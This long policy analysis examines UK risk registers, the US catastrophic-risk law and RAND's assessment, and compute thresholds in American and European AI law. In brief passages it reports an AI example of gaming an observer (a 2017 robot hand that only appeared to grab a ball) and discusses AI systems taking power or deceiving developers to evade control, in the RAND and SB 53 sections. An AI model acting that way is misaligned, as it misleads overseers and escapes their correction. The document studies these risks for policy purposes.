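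Another problem is that the impact scale stops at 5. A future pandemic and a major failure of the water supply both score 5 for impact, and human extinction could score no higher. Leaving out unlikely extremes may also exclude the outcomes that existential-risk researchers study. For example, the Global Priorities Project thought that the most likely levels of climate warming were very unlikely to cause extinction and worried instead about the extremes. It cited an estimate that medium-high emissions would bring a 3% chance of eventual warming of 10°C.

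Covid-19 showed how badly officials can misjudge a hazard when it takes a form they have not experienced. In 2017 they gave pandemic flu and new infectious diseases the same likelihood score, 4. They thought a flu pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain, but that a new disease, such as a novel coronavirus, would kill up to 100. Lord Arbuthnot compared the estimate of up to 100 deaths with the 211,000 deaths from Covid-19 since then when he opened a House of Lords debate in January 2023.

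### The Lords inquiry

Arbuthnot had chaired a House of Lords committee on risk planning, which the Lords appointed in October 2020, during the pandemic. Its inquiry covered all kinds of disruptive hazard, so it was broader than the one Bowerman's group had given up on, but it took evidence on AI and engineered diseases and received the written government response that the group had wanted. The committee also had the sympathetic members that Bowerman had thought necessary. Its twelve members included Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary and vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that had worked with Cambridge researchers.

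CSER sent one of the 99 written submissions, *Written evidence (RSK0063)*. In it, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues asked the committee to make sure that government risk assessment could handle global catastrophic and existential risks. They divide a catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that breaks down, a way for the damage to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic, for example, a disease attacks the human body and spreads through transport networks, and the authorities notice it too late to contain it.

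This approach shifts attention from the hazard to the systems it could damage. A stronger power grid or food supply would help in several kinds of disaster, including some that nobody has predicted. Avin and colleagues also wanted regular, open horizon-scanning across different areas of risk, earlier safety checks on new defence technology, and British leadership on arms control for military AI. These requests are more specific than most macrostrategy, but several would still need a department, a budget and a timetable.

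The House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) likewise preferred general resilience to forecasting risks one at a time. Several witnesses with no obvious connection to existential-risk research had argued for something similar. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and a colleague suggested starting from the knock-on effects of disasters, because these are often similar even when the disasters differ. Professor Jim Hall, who had tested the electricity system for the National Infrastructure Commission, reported that 40% of the failures he simulated caused other infrastructure to fail too.

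The committee also criticised how the classified assessment scored risks. At the time, the assessment looked only two years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of civil emergencies, defended this by saying that uncertainty grows with time, but Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute wanted officials to consider how fast a risk could change, which they called its velocity, as well as its current level. The committee noted that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and doubted that anyone could set priorities from a chart based on them.

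Its main proposal for how government is organised was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside any department and headed by a government chief risk officer. The office would audit the country's preparations, commission research and keep a library of lessons from past emergencies. About six months earlier, Ord and his co-authors had called for a chief risk officer in *Future Proof*, a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The report borrowed a model from large companies, where some people manage risks, others oversee them and independent auditors check both.

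### What the government did

In the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed "with the spirit" of the committee's report, but this committed them to very little. In their Resilience Framework, published in December 2022, they promised a head of resilience and an annual statement to Parliament. However, the new post was inside the Cabinet Office, so its holder would work for the government whose plans needed checking.

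The UK Government's 2023 *National Risk Register* was the first to draw directly on the classified assessment. In the foreword, the deputy prime minister said officials had left information out only for specific reasons, such as national security. A progress report from the UK Government (2026) describes who now does the work. The table compares the main requests with what had happened by July 2026.

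| Request | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Look further than two years ahead | Extended the period to five years, but kept two years for malicious risks |
| Stop averaging different kinds of harm, as the former chief scientific adviser John Beddington urged | Now bases the score on the most severe consequences |
| Account for slow, long-term risks | Published a separate analysis of chronic risks in 2025 |
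| Reduce secrecy | Based the public register on the classified assessment |
| Let outsiders challenge the assessment | Set up expert panels with independent chairs |
| Renew the biological security strategy and track its progress | Published a new strategy in 2023 and a report on its implementation in 2026 |
| Create an independent office under a chief risk officer | Kept the work inside the Cabinet Office, where a new COBR Directorate has led it since 2025 |

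The government was most willing to change how officials assess risks, but it did not give an independent body the power to audit them. It also kept the system in which one department leads on each risk, although a witness had told the committee that this system had left the country badly underprepared for Covid-19. Even the five-year period was partly a return to old practice, because the public register had used it in 2017.

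### Where AI appears

Officials recognised in the 2023 register that AI poses risks but did not list it among the acute risks, which are sudden events that call for an emergency response. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the plan for a central team to monitor AI risks but objected to AI's omission from the acute risks. It pointed out that AI could make accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation worse.

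Two years later, officials included AI in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a new UK Government document. It covers 26 risks that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life, from climate change to skills shortages. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which produced it, thought that scoring probability and impact worked less well for long-lasting risks that affect many systems at once. They used expert workshops and existing scenarios instead, then mapped how one risk could make another worse. This method answers part of the objection to the register, because nobody has to guess the chance of something unprecedented happening within five years.

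The chapter on AI concentrates on frontier systems. It discusses bias, disinformation, fraud, job losses, cyberattacks and the possible use of AI to design biological weapons. It also warns that progress could outpace safety measures and that countries might enter an arms race, but it does not mention loss of control. The chapter lists the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, among the things that reduce the risk.

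Loss of control fits neither of the government's categories well. It could happen suddenly, unlike the gradual harms that officials call chronic, but there is no past case from which to estimate its likelihood as an acute risk. The guidance for organisations that want to use the analysis asks people to think 20 years ahead and not to reject anything at first as too improbable, but it also warns against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and says that the future will probably be mixed. That advice is sensible for most workshops, but it could discourage people from dwelling on a future in which humanity permanently loses control.

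The analysis may also go out of date quickly. According to the analysis, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, or grows eight- to sixteen-fold in a year. Yet ministers promised the next edition only by the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. That is a long interval for AI, even if it is reasonable for studying an ageing population.

The 2026 register partly addresses the think tank's complaint. Officials responsible for each acute risk must now show how chronic risks such as AI affect it, and the guide explains that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. New entries cover failures of digital systems and data infrastructure. The guide's summary of changes in this edition does not mention loss of control.

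In February, an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk. He made no promise about the register, but said that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The science minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked how departments were preparing together. He replied in another written answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that many experts took the possibility of loss of control seriously. Officials are therefore considering the risk, but a hospital or power company that plans from the national register will not necessarily learn what they have concluded or what it should do.

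### How much was the researchers' doing?

Much of the evidence that researchers influenced these events comes from the researchers themselves. CSER's fullest claims are in an impact case study that Cambridge submitted to a national assessment of university research in 2021. The assessment affects how much public money universities receive, so Cambridge had a financial incentive to present the centre's work favourably. Six of the case study's twelve items of supporting evidence are testimonials, including one from Lord Browne.

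The claim about the parliamentary group is the most convincing. The paper recommending the group came first, CSER's staff helped create it, and the group's coordinator said that without the centre's research it "would not exist". Lord Bird confirmed that his campaign and bill would not have started without the centre. Both had worked closely with CSER, but were also in a position to know. However, they confirm only that the centre helped produce a discussion group and an unsuccessful bill.

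Other claims have weaker evidence. CSER says that it inspired Finland to commission the 2017 report, and supports this with a testimonial from a professor of international relations. It also claims significant influence on a European Commission white paper about AI, but its evidence is a copy of the advice it sent, which does not show whether the Commission changed anything as a result.

CSER also takes some credit for OpenAI's decision in 2019 to delay publishing some of its results. A 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, by researchers from CSER, Oxford and elsewhere, had recommended more care about publication. But OpenAI staff had helped write it, so the company may have been acting on views its own people already held.

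It is even harder to say who changed the risk register, because ministers might well have lengthened the two-year period without hearing from anyone at Cambridge. Covid-19 had embarrassed the officials responsible for the register, and the National Audit Office, two Commons committees and several chief scientific advisers had all criticised the country's planning. Some of the criticism was much older, including a 2012 Government Office for Science review of unlikely but very damaging risks, which included a way of classifying them by more than likelihood and impact.

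The researchers may have mattered more by having proposals ready when the pandemic made people look for them. Ord had been discussing extreme risks with officials for about seven years by the time *Future Proof* appeared, and Rees could argue for reform from inside the committee. Yet the proposal the government most clearly declined was for a chief risk officer, which both the think tank and the committee wanted. The drafts and advice that ministers saw might show why, but the British government normally keeps such papers closed for 20 years.

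## The US catastrophic-risk law and RAND's assessment

British researchers spent years trying to interest officials in extreme risks, but in the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022, required officials to assess them. The government turned to RAND for the first assessment. RAND is a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for federal agencies.

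### How the bill passed

The stated purpose of the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) was to set up a committee drawn from several agencies. Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, introduced the bill in June 2022 with Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan. LegiScan's *US SB4488* also lists John Cornyn, a Republican, and Margaret Hassan, a Democrat, as sponsors. Under the version that the Congressional Budget Office summarised in *S. 4488, Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the committee would assess the risks, the President would write a strategy, and the Department of Homeland Security would run an exercise to test it.

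One argument for such legislation was about cost. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington non-profit, pointed out in *Global Risk* that Covid-19 had cost the country over $16 trillion, while the White House wanted $65 billion, about 0.4% of that, to help prevent the next pandemic. The comparison makes prevention look somewhat better than it should, because nobody knows how much of the next pandemic's cost the $65 billion would avoid.

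The Senate never held a separate vote on the bill. Its sponsors got a revised version into the annual defence authorisation act, which often carries smaller measures. The revised version gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of the same department. They have extensive experience with hurricanes, but they do not control nuclear weapons or regulate AI companies.

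### What the Act requires

The Act is now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It counts a risk as existential only if humanity could die out. AI systems taking permanent control of the world but keeping people alive would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's wider definition, but not under the Act. It could still count as a global catastrophic risk, which the Act says covers anything that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. The Act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war and supervolcanoes. It refers to "emerging technologies" but does not name AI.

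The Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA administrator must coordinate an assessment of catastrophic risk with senior officials from across the government, including the Treasury, the Pentagon and NASA. They had a year to report to four congressional committees and must report again every ten years. Each report must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, forecast how it will change over the next ten years, and recommend any legislation that would help.

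They must also add an annex to the government's emergency plans, with a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe. The planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise unable to help much. Within a year of adding the annex, FEMA must run an exercise to test the strategy. Within a year of the exercise, the Secretary must report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise.

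Congress set no deadline for the annex itself, however. The deadlines for the exercise and the final report both run from the annex, so neither is due until the annex is written. The Act also authorises no spending, and according to the U.S. Code it gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

The strategy covers only the response to a catastrophe: food, water, shelter, public warnings, and help from allies. The Act does not require anyone to make a catastrophe less likely.

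### How RAND assessed the risks

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues wrote it at a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND announced the results in its newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress.

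The researchers searched academic databases and other unclassified literature. For each hazard, they asked how it could lead to catastrophe, what harm it could do, how good the evidence was and what could reduce the risk. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes losing control over one's own life. The last category covers some of what the Act's definition of existential risk leaves out.

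Existential-risk research also entered the assessment through its discussion of ethics, which shows officials the values behind the field's priorities. Willis and colleagues credit Bostrom with prompting much of the academic work on existential risk. They set out the utilitarian case for giving it priority, which depends on the number of people who might live in the future, perhaps 80 trillion. They also give objections, including the political scientist Joseph Nye's worry about a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one", and say they designed their method to be acceptable to people on either side.

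The Act asked for likelihoods, but Willis and colleagues mainly described how each catastrophe might unfold, so that planners could see where to intervene. For several hazards, they had too little evidence to trust any probability estimate. They also thought that ranking such different processes by probability would hide more than it revealed.

RAND could give figures for hazards that have left physical traces. Geological records suggest a supereruption about once every 15,000 years, or roughly a 1 in 500 chance over 30 years. An asteroid about 3 km across hits the Earth about once every 10 million years, or about a 1 in 330,000 chance over 30 years. RAND reported other people's estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century, which range from negligible to more than 80%. The summary gives no number for AI and describes the likelihood as "deeply uncertain".

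### What RAND concluded about AI

Willis and colleagues thought AI was fundamentally different from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. They compared it to "pouring gas on a fire" because it mostly makes other dangers worse, either when someone uses it to cause harm or when it fails in a system that people depend on. For example, a faulty warning system might lead a president to believe that enemy missiles were on the way. Someone could also use a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, although they would still have to make them, which is much harder.

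They also explained how an AI system can meet its target without doing what its makers wanted. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand whenever a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only appeared to have grabbed the ball.

Despite these examples, Willis and colleagues found inadequate evidence that AI would cause a global catastrophe within 30 years. They were not entirely consistent about how the risk would change. In a table, they list it as increasing over the next decade, but in the text they say that the uncertainty is too great to determine the change with any confidence.

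Treating AI mainly as an amplifier of other risks affects which departments would deal with it. If the danger is that AI makes pandemics or nuclear war more likely, the health and defence departments can add it to work they already do. No department does work that could obviously be extended to cover an AI system that pursues its own goals against human wishes.

The options for reducing the risk include safer development, human oversight, the ability to withdraw a system that goes wrong, and a pause in AI development until safety measures are ready. But the entry for AI under response and recovery is "not applicable", because Willis and colleagues thought there were too many unknown ways for an AI catastrophe to happen. Since the annex is about response, the people planning it would find little to use in the AI chapter.

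This entry is too pessimistic, because a hospital without power needs generators whether a storm or an AI system brought down the grid. The Cambridge researchers who advised the House of Lords recommended planning around vital systems for this reason, and the Act similarly directs planners to assume that infrastructure has failed, whatever the cause. Elsewhere in their report, Willis and colleagues themselves favour measures that would help in many kinds of disaster.

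### How the 30-year question shaped the answer

The Act's influence is clearest in a passage on whether AI systems could take power from humanity. Willis and colleagues first call the likelihood over a long period, such as 100 years, "unknowable", because nobody can predict how the technology will develop or how people will use it. They then say there is "no compelling evidence" that AI systems could take power in the next 30 years.

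The 30-year cutoff comes from the Act, and nothing in AI research supports dividing the question there. The first answer is that nobody can know, while the second is that nobody has shown it to be possible, which a busy official could easily take to mean that the risk is low. But if the first answer is right, predictions about the technology over three decades also call for caution. Willis and colleagues similarly warn in their chapter on method that low confidence in an outcome does not make it improbable.

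The support for the 30-year statement is weak. Its footnote cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether the sudden appearance of new abilities in language models is a mirage. Neither subject settles whether AI could take control. Shortly afterwards, the chapter reports a study in which 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. The year 2050 falls within the 30-year period, and Congress had asked for expert estimates in the Act.

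Willis and colleagues had a reason not to rely on this figure: they doubted that asking experts for probabilities works when a risk is very new or poorly understood, and surveys of opinion cannot make up for missing evidence. But their summary included the equally doubtful range for nuclear war, and they could have done the same for AI, with a warning.

Congress would have avoided some of the trouble if it had asked what the government would need to have ready before AI systems could escape human control, and how long the preparations would take. RAND could then have answered without predicting whether the danger would arrive before 2054. If some preparations took ten years, officials would have a reason to start even if they thought the danger was decades away.

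### What the government had delivered by 2026

The table lists the main duties and what is known about the results. RAND wrote its assessment to help the department meet its obligations, but the assessment does not necessarily reflect the department's views, so the department may have told Congress more than RAND published.

| Duty in the Act | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the risks | December 2023 | RAND published its assessment in October 2024 |
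| Estimate the total risk over 30 years | December 2023 | RAND gave no total, but thought overall risk was rising |
| Estimate each threat where "feasible and credible" | December 2023 | RAND gave figures for some hazards but none of its own for AI |
| List all potential threats, even very unlikely ones | December 2023 | RAND covered the six hazards |
| Add a strategy to the emergency plans | None | Uncertain |
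| Test the strategy in an exercise | One year after the annex | Not due until there is an annex |
| Report on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise | Not due until there has been an exercise |
| Assess the risks again | December 2033 | Not yet due |

RAND's main recommendations are to use comprehensive risk assessments, fund more research, make plans where the evidence is good enough, work with other countries, and adapt planning to uncertainty that research cannot remove. Congress had asked for legislative proposals, but these recommendations would need several more steps before anyone could vote on them. Making plans only where the evidence is good enough also means planning for AI later than for most other risks, because Willis and colleagues found so little evidence about it.

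The duties have not changed, and PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required*, a copy of the reporting section updated in September 2026, still names the Secretary and the FEMA administrator. But the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *FEMA Act of 2025* (2025) would take FEMA out of the Department of Homeland Security and make it an independent agency of cabinet rank. The two officials would then run separate organisations, and each could more easily leave the shared work to the other. The committee approved the bill 57 to 3 in September 2025, according to Cogent Strategies' *The Most Significant Federal Disaster Overhaul in Decades Is Coming*, but the full House had still not voted on it when a council reviewing FEMA reported in May 2026.

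The FEMA Review Council wants state and local governments to lead the response to disasters, with the federal government in support. Its recommendations, summarised by the National Special Districts Association in *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026), include standards for catastrophic planning and exercises, so the reforms could be an opportunity to write the annex. However, the Act tells planners to assume that state and local governments can barely function, so a system that relies on them to lead would be weakest in the disasters the Act covers. The council expects the changes to take two or three years, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, thinks many of them would probably need new legislation.

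### Does a legal duty keep the work alive?

Governments often file reports of this kind and forget them. In *Substantiation of assertions in email text* (2021), a self-published document, a FEMA research lead makes the more serious allegation that the agency suppressed earlier national risk assessments, leaving the country unprepared for Covid-19 and its medical stockpile empty. This is one person's account, and a stockpile can run down for other reasons. If the account is even partly right, a good assessment can reach the responsible agency and still have no effect.

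Supporters of the Act can reply that it makes an assessment harder to forget, because it names two officials and sets a date when four committees can start asking questions. RAND's report came late, but it probably would not exist without the Act, and the next one is due in 2033 whoever is president. By contrast, Britain's new analysis of chronic risks rests only on a ministerial promise. Two weeks after RAND's assessment was published, the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. called it an "excellent starting point for a continuing discussion" in *Global Existential Risks* (2024).

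The law requires an assessment only once a decade, which suits supervolcanoes better than AI. Willis and colleagues' examples of language models include GPT-4 and PaLM, which newer systems have long since overtaken, and the department does not have to look at the subject again for another seven years. Only the assessment has to be repeated, and it commits nobody to act on its findings. Congress could strengthen the Act considerably by setting a deadline for the annex, which would make the exercise and the final report fall due as well.

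## Computing thresholds in American and European law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act assigns work to federal officials but places no duties on AI companies. A law that regulates AI companies must define which ones it covers. Since 2023, American and European lawmakers have done this partly by setting thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers concerned about catastrophic risk had suggested this method, and the first threshold that a government adopted had appeared in one of their papers three months earlier.

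### Why researchers chose computing power

Developers need data, algorithms and chips to build an AI model. Anyone who gets hold of an algorithm or a dataset can copy it at almost no cost, but only a few firms can make advanced chips or the machines that print their circuits. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this makes computing power an unusually good point for governments to intervene. A large training run is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Officials can also count chips and stop a buyer from getting them. Researchers call the use of computing power to regulate AI "compute governance".

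"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", published in February 2024, describes 12 possible measures, from compulsory reports on large training runs to an international register of chips and a system in which several parties must approve a risky run. Its 19 contributors, who disagreed about which measures were desirable, included five people from OpenAI as well as Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, two of the Cambridge researchers who had worked on British policy. The American and European thresholds rely on compulsory reporting, one of the mildest measures. The paper came out after officials had chosen their figures, so it is a good guide to the reasoning but cannot have persuaded them.

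Regulators also wanted something they could check before a model reached the public. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a company planning to spend millions of dollars on a training run has to estimate its computing needs in advance. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists or count its users before it is in use. A firm that rents out chips can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Because computing is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

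However, the connection between computing and danger is indirect. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm if someone misuses them or they pursue the wrong goal. Heim and Koessler note that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

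They also list the questions a legislator has to answer, including which risks matter and what developers above the threshold must do. Another of these questions is how much computing it takes for the danger to begin, and work on existential risk offered little help in answering it.

### Where the figures came from

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggested that one simple approach would be to treat any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations, as potentially dangerous. Anderljung and his colleagues did not think any existing general model was dangerous enough to need regulating, so they were considering an exemption for every model below the threshold.

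They expected the exemption to become less safe over time, as models below the threshold grew more capable. They also discussed a way to narrow the rule. If tests showed that a model lacked dangerous abilities, regulators could exempt every model they expected to perform worse. The law would then cover only models that went beyond what regulators already understood.

President Biden used the same figure in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Biden required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law.

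The matching number suggests the drafters knew the paper but does not prove they took the figure from it. Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says that various scholars and AI companies had supported such a threshold, so the idea could have reached the drafters in several ways. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls the threshold arbitrary and the order a triumph for people who think AI could threaten humanity's existence within a decade. It adds that hardly anyone in Washington had taken that risk seriously a year earlier.

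In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required regular reports, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Europe put its threshold into legislation, which is much harder to undo. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that compute entered the negotiations late and that negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶. It credits GovAI with suggesting regulation by compute and cites the July 2023 paper for the idea of an exact threshold. The highest threshold considered was 100,000 times the lowest, so the evidence evidently left much to political judgement. By 7 December 2023, a compromise text automatically treated models above 10²⁵ as "systemic", according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

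Nobody seems to have published a full explanation of why negotiators chose 10²⁵. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, says the threshold was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the best ones at the time of drafting. Hacker (2023), a law professor, complained on 9 December that the threshold was too high, since he knew of only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above it.

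The two thresholds also reflected different aims. In 2024, the American threshold was higher than the amount of computation used to train almost any existing model, and it would have given officials early notice of the next generation. The European threshold covered the best existing models as well. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

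The July 2023 paper was about models that could be dangerous, but the Act's definition changed this to models that are among the best. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* questions whether these are the same. They aren't necessarily, because a leading model could turn out to be fairly harmless, and an older one could still help someone build a weapon.

Reaching the American threshold costs about ten times as much as reaching the European one. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching each threshold on Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming that they ran at 40% of their top speed and cost $2 an hour. On those assumptions, 10²⁶ operations take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs brings the total to about $104 million, or about $10 million for the European threshold. Few companies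 had spent $100 million on one run, but many had spent $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected.

### Measuring a model against the lines

For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter.

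Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is almost four times the European threshold but 38% of the American one. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross 10²⁶ with a model of the same size.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers also report an estimate based on their hardware, so that regulators can compare it with the first. Meta reported using H100 chips for a total of about 31 million chip-hours. If each chip averaged 40% of its top speed of roughly 990 trillion operations a second (for the type of arithmetic that Meta used), the total is about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates differ by about 16%, but both fall between the European and American thresholds. An error of that size would matter only for a model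 very close to a threshold.

### California tries twice

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill kept Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added that the training must have cost over $100 million. In a letter quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, Wiener defended the threshold as a clear way to exclude existing public models, which he said developers had already tested for highly hazardous abilities.

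On Clark's figures, the compute test and the cost test were almost equivalent in 2024, but they would soon have diverged. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. By 2026, a run of 10²⁶ operations might therefore have cost about $50 million. Since the law applied only to models that met both tests, a model trained at that price would have been exempt, despite being as powerful as one that met both tests in 2024.

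SB 1047 would have required much more of companies than Biden's order did. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

The investor Ben Horowitz mocked the threshold as a limit on mathematics and asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, objected that she saw no clear scientific support for using compute to measure risk. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigned for the bill, replied that compute was "sort of the best thing we have".

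Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so it could apply strict standards to even basic uses of a large model.

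Newsom then asked for advice from a group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and concluded that compute was the most attractive threshold based on a model's cost, but that it usually worked best alongside other metrics. The report put more weight on making companies disclose what they were doing, protecting whistleblowers and collecting incident reports.

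Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The new law again sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but now explicitly counts any later training by the developer. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers above the computing threshold must publish a report when they release a new model.

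Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, including when a model evades its developer's control. The law thus covers loss of control, an idea from the existential-risk literature, but sets its threshold far below extinction.

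SB 53 also requires developers to report incidents in which a model deceives them to get around controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The low maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is a weakness. If the chance of getting caught were one in four, a company that cared only about money would hide any incident that cost more than $250,000 to report. Reputation and whistleblower protections may matter more than the fine.

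Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for concentrating on the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same compute threshold. The main change was to what a company must do after crossing it. Heim and Koessler had argued that crude measures should trigger less burdensome and less final obligations, and SB 53's obligations differ from SB 1047's in broadly that way.

### Does the number still pick out the right models?

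Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. JOLT Digest (2026) gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and gets powerful abilities for a fraction of the operations. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, below even the European threshold.

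This seems to be a reason to lower the thresholds, but there are also reasons to raise them. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute used in training had been growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold roughly every 20 months. If the AI Act is meant to cover models that match the most advanced ones, its threshold should rise as those models use more compute. Society may also learn to defend itself against abilities that were once dangerous. Officials cannot decide whether to raise or lower the thresholds until they decide whether to cover models above a fixed level of danger or the most advanced models of the day.

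Developers have also shifted some computing to after the main training run. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main run, because later training usually added about 1% and at most about 14% for general models. Yet they cited research suggesting that improvements after the main run could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A year later, Heim wrote the Commission's study with Erben and two others. It recommends counting all computing that directly changes the released model's parameters. By then, the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of its computing budget on later training for its R1 model. The four researchers admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

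Counting later training still leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions. Models such as OpenAI's o1 perform better when they use more computing on each question, but neither law counts it when a customer uses the model, because training is over by then. Two users could therefore get quite different performance from the same model, even though its legal status is the same for both.

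The number of models above the threshold is a more immediate difficulty for regulators. In July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially crossed 10²⁵ operations, and outsiders estimated that a few more had. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably cross that threshold within months. Clark's prediction seems to have been right.

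GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning meant to help officials plan for this. They expected 103 to 306 models to exceed 10²⁵ operations of training compute by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 to exceed 10²⁶. If they are right, raising the European threshold to the American level would help for a few years at most. They also considered a threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which they expected to include about 14 to 16 models a year.

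Erben and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so a threshold that moves with the computing used for other models would suit their purpose well. It would be awkward for companies, though, because a developer's legal duties would depend on how much computing its rivals had used, which those rivals often keep secret. For now, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations and reviewing it twice a year.

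Defenders of thresholds accept most of these problems but reply that the number is only meant to select which models to examine. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), another GovAI paper, treats compute as a way to identify models that may need scrutiny, and test results as a way to tell when a model needs stronger safety measures. Heim and Koessler compare this with EU law on online platforms, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks but does not presume that those platforms are dangerous.

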